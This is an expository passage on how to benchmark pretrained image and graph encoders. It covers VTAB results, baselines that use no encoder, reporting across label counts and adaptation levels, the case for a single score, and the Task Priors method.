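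Pretrained image encoders can also do worse than networks trained from scratch. In VTAB, variational autoencoders and related models did. Even after Zhai and colleagues tuned each method extensively, the supervised encoder scored 57.8% at estimating a camera's elevation from 1,000 labels, while a network trained from scratch scored 79.1%. Averaged over all 19 tasks, though, the supervised encoder led by 12 points.

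In *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026) argue for a second baseline, a simple method that trains no encoder. On Cora, a network of papers linked by citations, an untrained encoder scored 73.2%, and self-supervised pretraining raised this to 80.1%, averaged over eight methods. Averaging each paper's word counts with those of its neighbours twice, with no encoder, scored higher, at 82.0%. For images, the equivalent might be a linear classifier on simple colour and edge statistics.

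The baseline can also distort the measured gain. On another dataset, a linear classifier trained for only 100 steps gained 9.6 points from pretraining. Multiplying each set of features by one positive number, so that all sets had the same average length, cut the gain to 1.2 points. This rescaling cannot change which classes a linear classifier can separate. The untrained encoder's features were about 25 times smaller, so the short training run had not reached a good solution for them.

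### What to report

Benchmarks should report accuracy at several label counts. The error curves of two encoders can cross, so a score at one label count identifies the best encoder only near that count. With frozen encoders, the extra measurements take little compute, because researchers compute the features once and refit only the classifier. A range such as 1, 4, 16 and 64 labels per class, plus all the labels, would cover most uses. The number of classes should stay fixed along the curve, or a reader cannot tell whether it or the label count changed the ranking. The same plot should include baselines, since their ranking can also change with the label count. On Cora, pretraining beat the encoder-free method by 8.7 points with one label per class but lost with 20.

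Reporting results for each dataset, grouped by closeness to the pretraining labels, can reveal patterns that an overall average would hide. In VTAB, self-supervised encoders were far behind supervised ones on ordinary photographs, about level on satellite and medical images, and slightly ahead on scene structure. The self-supervised methods in that study date from 2014 to 2018, so the gaps are out of date. *AVA-Bench* (2025) divides the results by skill instead of by subject, and tests encoders on 14 separate visual abilities.

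Testing encoders at several levels of adaptation, with a nearest-centroid or nearest-neighbour score, a linear score and a fine-tuned score, shows whether an encoder's lead depends on the classifier. The features need the same normalisation throughout, because Marks and colleagues found that normalising them greatly improved the scores of some encoders, such as MaskFeat (a masked method), and made no difference to others, such as DINO. With normalisation, nearest-neighbour and linear rankings of self-supervised encoders were almost identical (a correlation of 0.99), so one of the two may be enough when all the encoders are self-supervised. Gwilliam and Shrivastava's results on Cars showed that both are needed when one of the encoders is supervised.

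Researchers should compute confidence intervals for the difference between two encoders by testing both on the same tasks. They should also state which sources of variation the intervals leave out, such as differences between pretraining runs or between sets of datasets.

Copetti and colleagues recommend reporting the classifier's optimiser, penalty and training length, and giving separate results for the average over methods, the method chosen on validation data, and the best method on the test data. Only the second estimates what a user would get. They also found that rankings carried over much better between linear classifiers than between architectures. Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, had a median of 0.93 when they changed the linear classifier and 0.57 when they changed the encoder's architecture. A pretraining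 method's lead with a ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that it will also lead with a transformer.

### The case for a single number

Reporting every combination of five label counts, three levels of adaptation and ten datasets gives 150 scores per encoder. Most encoders will have the best score in at least one combination, so authors could highlight the results that favour their own method. A single score computed under fixed rules makes this harder and lets readers compare papers published years apart.

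VTAB takes less compute than FewTrans. Zhai and colleagues could fine-tune and test a ResNet-50 on all 19 VTAB tasks in three hours on one GPU. Full fine-tuning on 600 FewTrans tasks took 13.3 hours, so running 600 tasks on each of ten datasets would take about five and a half days.

The ranking of methods by a single score can be fairly stable. Zhai and colleagues tried seven other ways of combining the 19 results, including average ranks and geometric means, and each gave nearly the same order as the plain average (Kendall's correlation above 0.87). More extensive tuning raised all the scores but mostly preserved the order.

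They also state exactly what such a score estimates:

$$\text{Score}_n(A)=\mathbb{E}_{T\sim P}\big[E_T(A(D_T^n))\big]$$

Here $A$ is the whole method, including pretraining and adaptation, $D_T^n$ is a set of $n$ labelled examples from task $T$, $E_T$ measures accuracy on that task, and $P$ is the distribution of tasks that matter. The score depends on $n$ and $P$, so it is useful to readers with similar tasks and a similar number of labels.

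A single task can decide which of two closely matched representations ranks higher on a benchmark. With extensive tuning and 1,000 labels, supervised pretraining averaged 71.2% on VTAB, and adding a self-supervised rotation task raised this to 71.5%. The combined method scored 17.4 points higher at counting objects in simulated scenes. Without that task, the supervised encoder would have averaged 0.7 points higher than the combined method.

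Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *Task Priors*, propose replacing the list of tasks with an explicit probability distribution. They describe a task by which pairs of images share a label. A chosen reference encoder gives each pair $(i,j)$ a similarity $K_{ij}$, and the pair shares a label with probability $\sigma(K_{ij}/T)$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the temperature $T$ controls how closely tasks follow the reference. If the encoder under test gives the pair a similarity of $M_{ij}$, its average score and the variance of that score across tasks are

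$$\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,\sigma(K_{ij}/T),\qquad \sum_{i,j}M_{ij}^2\,\sigma(K_{ij}/T)\big(1-\sigma(K_{ij}/T)\big)$$

The scores can be computed without labeling images or fitting a classifier. On 8,192 photographs, encoders with higher average scores also tended to vary less between tasks. The scores correlated imperfectly with the accuracy of linear probes on tasks drawn from the same distribution.

The reference encoder strongly influences the result. If $T$ is 0.25 and the reference assigns similarities of 0.5 and −0.5 to two pairs, the pairs share a label with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. An encoder that agrees with the reference on both pairs then scores 0.38, and one that reverses them scores −0.38. Patel and Balestriero used EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, as their main reference, and an EfficientNet scored highest, ahead of newer vision transformers. This may be partly because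 it resembled the reference.

The formula also has no term for the number of labels. It comes from the error of a linear probe on the images used to fit it, so it cannot show two encoders swapping ranks as the number of labels grows. The bias towards the reference is easier to test, because multiplying two task distributions amounts to adding their similarity matrices. A reference built from one supervised and one self-supervised encoder would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of reference.
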